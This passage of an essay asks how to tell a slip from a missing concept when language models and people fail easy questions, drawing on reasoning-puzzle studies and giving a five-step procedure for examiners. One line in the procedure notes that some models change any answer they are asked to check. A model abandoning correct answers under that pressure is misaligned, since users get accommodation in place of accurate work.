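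Frederick gave this question and two similar ones to 3,428 people, mostly university students, who averaged 1.24 right out of three. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18, so they missed about 27% of the questions, and just under half got all three right. Yet nearly every student there can solve an equation like 2x + 1.00 = 1.10.

Frederick also noted that people do far better than on the bat-and-ball question when asked about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more. The problem has the same structure and more awkward numbers, but no wrong answer comes quickly to mind. Someone who gets the bagel question right (12 cents) and the bat-and-ball question wrong has the necessary knowledge but failed to use it on easier numbers.

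Haste does not explain every answer of 10 cents. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), by Andrew Meyer and Frederick, reports 59 studies of the question with over 72,000 participants. Many participants kept their first answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Some of them may not understand "a dollar more than", or may read it as "a dollar".

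If competent people can fail an easy question 27% of the time, one failure is weak evidence that a solver lacks the concept. For example, if solvers without the concept fail the question 90% of the time, and the odds that a solver has the concept start at 4 to 1, those odds are still 1.2 to 1 after one failure. But Frederick chose his questions because they tempt people into a particular mistake, so his figure can't be used to estimate how often MIT students fail easy questions in general. It is a better guide to how people would do on the question about walking to the car wash, which also suggests a wrong answer.

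### Letters, beer and the missing middle

Another famous failure is harder to classify. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. In four early experiments with a total of 128 people, about 4% chose the right pair.

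People do much better when the rule is familiar. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". About three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none of the students solved the version with letters and numbers.

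The students who checked the 16-year-old know how to look for a case that would break a rule. They don't do so with letters and numbers, and people make the same choice again and again, so it isn't a momentary lapse. One defence of them is that the usual answer makes sense outside the laboratory, even though it is wrong for the four cards in the task. To check whether ravens are black, it is sensible to look at ravens and at black things, and hopeless to look at everything that isn't black.

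By the strict definition, these students lack a structured concept of an "if–then" rule, because they don't use the same knowledge wherever such a rule applies. This may be true of most people. The consistency criterion classifies them correctly, but it would be an exaggeration to say that they don't understand "if" at all. The same exaggeration is possible with machines.

Language models have shown a similar pattern. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave models Wason's task with both realistic and arbitrary rules. The models did better with the realistic ones. Like people, they also judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common sense. These models are now old, and newer ones have probably seen many discussions of the card task in training. But reasoning better about familiar material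 doesn't make a model different from people.

### What the objection gets right

People who solve hard questions but fail easy ones are in very different situations, and some of them don't understand the subject. Many of Mazur's students solved the hard problems without a correct idea of how current behaves, as their failure on the bulb question revealed, so it was a mistake to consider them capable. Benny's teacher would also have been wrong to excuse his decimal errors as carelessness. These cases don't support the objection that capable people fail easy questions, because applying the criterion to them gives the right result.

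The example of the MIT students does help defend a language model, at least against a critic who relies on one or two failures. But our confidence that the students merely slipped depends on other evidence that they can do the algebra. Anyone who compares a model with them needs similar evidence about the model. Success on a hard exam isn't enough, since Mazur's students had that too.

Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) goes further, arguing that people who aren't concentrating do something much like what GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, did, both when they read and when they talk. She wrote it after reading samples of GPT-2's text, which seemed fine when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she paid attention. She also recalled interviewing job applicants who all struck her as bright, though most couldn't solve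 a simple mathematics problem. Those who could solve it had seemed no brighter in conversation than the others.

Her applicants may have been nervous or may never have been able to solve the problem, so they don't show that inattention causes such failures. People also have an advantage in her comparison because they can start to concentrate. A distracted engineer who gets a bill wrong can sit down and check it. GPT-2 couldn't do anything comparable, so a lack of concentration didn't excuse its mistakes. Reasoning models come closer because they work through extra steps before answering. But those steps didn't help DeepSeek-R1 on every task in the potemkin study, so haste probably doesn't explain all of its failures there.

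## How can a slip be told from a missing concept?

If the distracted engineer sits down to check the bill and finds the error, we can be fairly sure it was a slip. Psychologists use the same method with subjects who can't explain themselves. They remove a possible obstacle and see whether the failure goes away.

Babies, for example, may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expected things to fall.

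The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky gave the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce English sounds. Researchers therefore raised Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

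### Fair tests for machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses both cases to argue that researchers should adjust for the conditions under which machines have to perform, as they do for babies and chimpanzees. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance.

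Researchers can also give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes that people can't see can make a network call a picture of a cat a dog. After putting a model of the human retina in front of the networks, researchers had to make larger changes to fool them. The altered cat then looked somewhat like a dog to people too, and people who saw it briefly often called it a dog.

One difference between people and networks held up under this kind of scrutiny. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network still performed at chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability, because the pictures were plain and people had the same two possible answers as the networks. The networks date from 2018,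 so the result is only weak evidence about current systems.

A comparison can also be unfair if researchers overestimate people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against *anthropofabulation*, scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human ability. Yang and colleagues took this risk when they assumed that careful people would get a perfect consistency score. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers should disregard people's errors as mere performance while counting a model's errors against it. An examiner could disregard slips by both people and models or count them for both, but either way has to measure how often people make them.

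### Three kinds of obstacle

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that when AI researchers distinguish competence from performance, they mostly warn that a model may do well without understanding, and seldom that it may do badly despite understanding. The paper describes three kinds of obstacle that could make a competent model fail.

The first is an extra demand in the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They compared asking a model which sentence is better with checking which one it assigns the higher probability. Checking probabilities often gave better results, especially for smaller models, because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a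 similar example from tests of whether models can track another person's false belief. A model with no training in answering questions may fail to reply in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability.

Unequal instructions can have the same effect. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples in their prompts, they did as well as people or better.

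Too little computation is another obstacle. Users of one experimental model can choose how many times it goes over a problem internally. In a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few passes it favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

The third obstacle is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to add on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. At one stage a network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still caused errors on new sums. It did better on these sums when further training removed the memorised answers.

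Millière and Rathkopf hold that an obstacle of the first kind excuses a failure only if it makes the model do worse and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Difficulty in carrying, for example, would not excuse a failure to add long numbers, because carrying is part of adding.

### When a hidden ability is only an excuse

With so many possible obstacles, a model's defender can find an excuse for any failure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success "under ideal conditions", so a defender can keep adding conditions until the model succeeds. To guard against this, the defender should say in advance which change will remove the failure. The model should also have trouble with other tasks that involve the same obstacle, but not with tasks that test the same concept without it.

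The change must not teach the solver what it was supposed to know already. One of Firestone's own examples has this problem. Networks shown a cat with elephant skin usually called it an elephant, because they went by texture. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide, and these networks learned to go by shape. Firestone takes this to show that such networks could have used shape but had no need to. The training shows only that networks can learn to use shape. It doesn't show that the original networks already knew how, just as a child's reading after a year of lessons doesn't show that the child could read before them. The puppet shows avoid this problem because they taught the babies nothing about gravity.

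### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than people on most of its analogy problems. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m.

Critics suspected that the model had seen many similar problems in training. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, and separately Damian Hodel and Jevin West, put the alphabet in a new order. One version begins:

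x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

In this alphabet, w comes after k and q comes after r. So if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places instead of one, so the answer is t n j a. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did considerably worse with the new alphabets, and the critics concluded that the models' earlier success depended on familiar material.

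Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not with analogies. They argued that solving such a problem requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models count badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to find the positions of letters, without being told to. GPT-4 did about as well with code as 196 people who had each solved six problems, but significantly worse than them without it.

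This reply rests on a tested prediction. The code didn't supply the rule behind each analogy, so GPT-4 had to find it itself, and its explanations were usually accurate when its answers were right. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rules, so its failures without code didn't show that it lacked this ability.

GPT-4's improvement with code is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because code wasn't the only difference between the two tests. GPT-4 had instructions to give only the answer in the test without code, but it usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning first when it used code. The reasoning alone might have produced much of the improvement. A third test, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code.

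Lewis and Mitchell answered in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the problems don't require knowing a letter's position. One can find r in the printed alphabet and read off the next letter without working out that r is the twelfth. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that Webb and colleagues hadn't tried code on alphabets made of symbols.

They are right about what the task requires, but Millière and Rathkopf, defending Webb and colleagues, argue that a model may still approach it in a way that involves counting. People also have to keep track of how many steps they have moved along the alphabet. They can do this easily by looking at it, but it may not be easy for a model.

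One of the six problem types offers a way to test this, because the solver only has to delete a repeated letter, so that x y l l k becomes x y l k. This requires neither counting nor knowledge of the alphabet. If counting is the obstacle, GPT-4 without code should do well on this type and badly on those where it has to move along the alphabet. If it fails on both, counting can't be the whole explanation. The main comparison in the 2024 reply combines all six types, so it can't settle the question.

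### Puzzles that get longer

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues set off a similar dispute in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take over a million. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent this.

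Alex Lawsen and other critics objected that a model can only write a limited amount of text, so it can't list a million moves however well it understands the puzzle. They also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't do this with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures.

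The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, because failing to solve an impossible puzzle shows nothing about reasoning. But neither objection explains why one of the models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, when it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves. Still, this failure isn't a hard-to-easy inconsistency, because the river crossing is not part of the Tower of Hanoi and each of its moves probably takes more thought to find.

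Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and reported that they did well. A model then doesn't have to write out a long list, but textbooks contain many such programs, so it might recall one without being able to work out the solution.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, tested another explanation of the collapse. They asked models for only the first moves of a puzzle with 10 disks and gave them a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Their fitted values imply that the chance of getting the whole list right falls to half at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models can write much longer lists, so output limits can't be the only cause.

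Raju and Netrapalli assume that the model works like a perfect solver whose internal settings are all slightly off. At each step of a long addition, a solver needs only two digits and a carry. The model also gives a little weight to digits that don't matter at that step. The resulting errors build up as the numbers get longer, and the model writes a wrong digit once their combined size passes a threshold. This leads to a formula for the accuracy, a, on a task of length c:

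a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc<sup>2</sup>)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong answers that compete with the right one at each step. The function γ(s, x) is the area under the curve t<sup>s−1</sup>e<sup>−t</sup> from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the whole area under it. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>. The following table uses q = 2 and r = 0.0001, and compares the result with a solver that slips on 0.46% of steps at random:

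| Length of task | Errors that build up | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When errors build up, the solver is almost perfect for a while and then gets worse quickly. Demski saw such a drop in models' arithmetic as a sign that they differ from people. They may well differ, but the drop doesn't show that a model has no method for adding, because random errors in applying a sound method can cause the same drop.

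Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models and eight tasks, including reversing a list, adding and multiplying, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case. The noise explanation also suggested that labelling each digit with its place should help a model keep track of which digit is which. According to the fitted values, Gemini 2.5 Flash without labels would correctly multiply a four-digit number by an eight-digit one about half the time. With labels, it would reach the same accuracy when the second number had about 17 digits, compared with 12 for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels. The new instructions also changed the method of multiplication and told the model to check certain steps carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

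The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break their assumption of one slightly imperfect solver. When they made it follow a fixed series of steps and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted. If they are right, Pro could use a single method when told to but didn't do so otherwise, which is closer to having a collection of habits than a structured concept of addition.

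A good fit is also limited evidence about the cause. The researchers fitted r and q separately for each model and task, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many gradual declines. Another version of the formula, in which errors build up more slowly, fitted about equally well. They preferred the version above because they found its values of q easier to interpret. But in binary addition each digit has only one possible wrong value, yet the fitted values of q were between 5.2 and 9.5. They also tested only repetitive tasks. And because they supplied the method for the Tower of Hanoi, their results can't show that the models in the 2025 study would have found it unaided.

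### The right answer to a different puzzle

Noise that builds up over many steps can't explain failures on very short questions. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 well-known puzzles into 149 altered versions with different answers. Many of the altered versions are easier than the originals. In one original, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without getting wet or using a bridge because the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day, so that answer no longer makes sense.

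The models solved nearly all the original puzzles but often gave the old solutions to the altered versions, an error the researchers call *phantom recall*. The best model, o3, got 59.7% of the altered versions right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, got 29.5%. Of the 105 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, o3 solved 48 and failed 57. We can't attribute the whole improvement to extra reasoning because the models may differ in other ways, but a lack of reasoning before answering doesn't explain all the failures.

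We would expect this from habitual associations. The researchers also report that people do much better on the altered puzzles. But some of the puzzles are odd. One version of the riddle asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. "Bald" is presumably the intended answer, because a bald dog has no fur to get wet, but a sensible person might reject both.

Phantom recall also doesn't prove that a model lacks a method for solving the puzzle, because a memorised answer may be interfering with one that works, as in the networks that learned to add on a circle. People who miss the bat-and-ball question but solve the one about the banana and the bagel have a similar problem. A fair test would give the altered puzzle a completely new story. If the model then solves it, the old answer was interfering, but if it still fails, it probably can't do the reasoning.

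### A procedure for one wrong answer

Suppose a model solves an exam problem in which a train speeds up steadily from rest to 30 metres per second in 60 seconds, keeps that speed for 120 seconds, and brakes steadily to a stop in another 60. Its average speed is the total distance, 5,400 metres, divided by the total time, 240 seconds, which is 22.5 metres per second.

The model then gets an easier question. Someone drives 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour and returns at 60. What is the average speed for the whole trip? The model answers 45, which is halfway between the two speeds. The correct answer is 40, because the trip covers 120 kilometres in three hours. An examiner can investigate the mistake in five steps:

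1. **Repeat the question.** Ask it 20 times, each time in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
2. **Reword it.** Keep the numbers, but mention the return journey first or replace the driver with a train.
3. **Ask for a check.** Don't say that the answer is wrong. Ask for checks of some correct answers too, because some models change whatever they are asked to check.
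4. **Remove the extra load.** Let the model write out its steps and use a calculator. Don't tell it to divide distance by time, since that is the concept under test.
5. **Try other questions on the same concept.** These three are useful:
   - What is the average speed of someone who drives for one hour at 30 and one hour at 60? (45)
   - A printer prints 60 pages at 30 a minute and another 60 at 60 a minute. What is its average rate? (40 pages a minute)
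   - After driving out at 30, how fast must the driver return to average 60 for the whole trip? (It is impossible, because the journey out has already used up the two hours.)

A model that slipped and a model that simply averages the speeds should give different results:

| Step | Slip | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 45 a few times out of 20 | 45 nearly every time |
| Reword | Mostly 40 | Still 45 |
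| Check | Corrects 45 and keeps right answers | Keeps 45, or changes right and wrong answers alike |
| Remove load | 40 | 45, with neat working |
| Other questions | 45, 40, impossible | 45, 45, 90 |

The last row is the most informative, because a model that averages speeds should get the first of the three questions right and the other two wrong in a predictable way. Such a model may have solved the train problem with a procedure for speed graphs that it doesn't connect to average speed in general. Repeating a question isn't enough to show whether the model lacks the concept or the question misled it.

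Results may also match neither column. If the model gets the printer problem right but answers 45 whenever someone drives out and back, it has the concept but falls back on a habitual answer when the story is familiar. If it handles trips with two or three stages and fails only on trips with thirty, small errors are probably building up. The examiner can test this by asking for the total distance and the total time separately. If those totals are wrong but the model correctly divides the distance by the time, it has the concept of average speed and has made a mistake in the adding.
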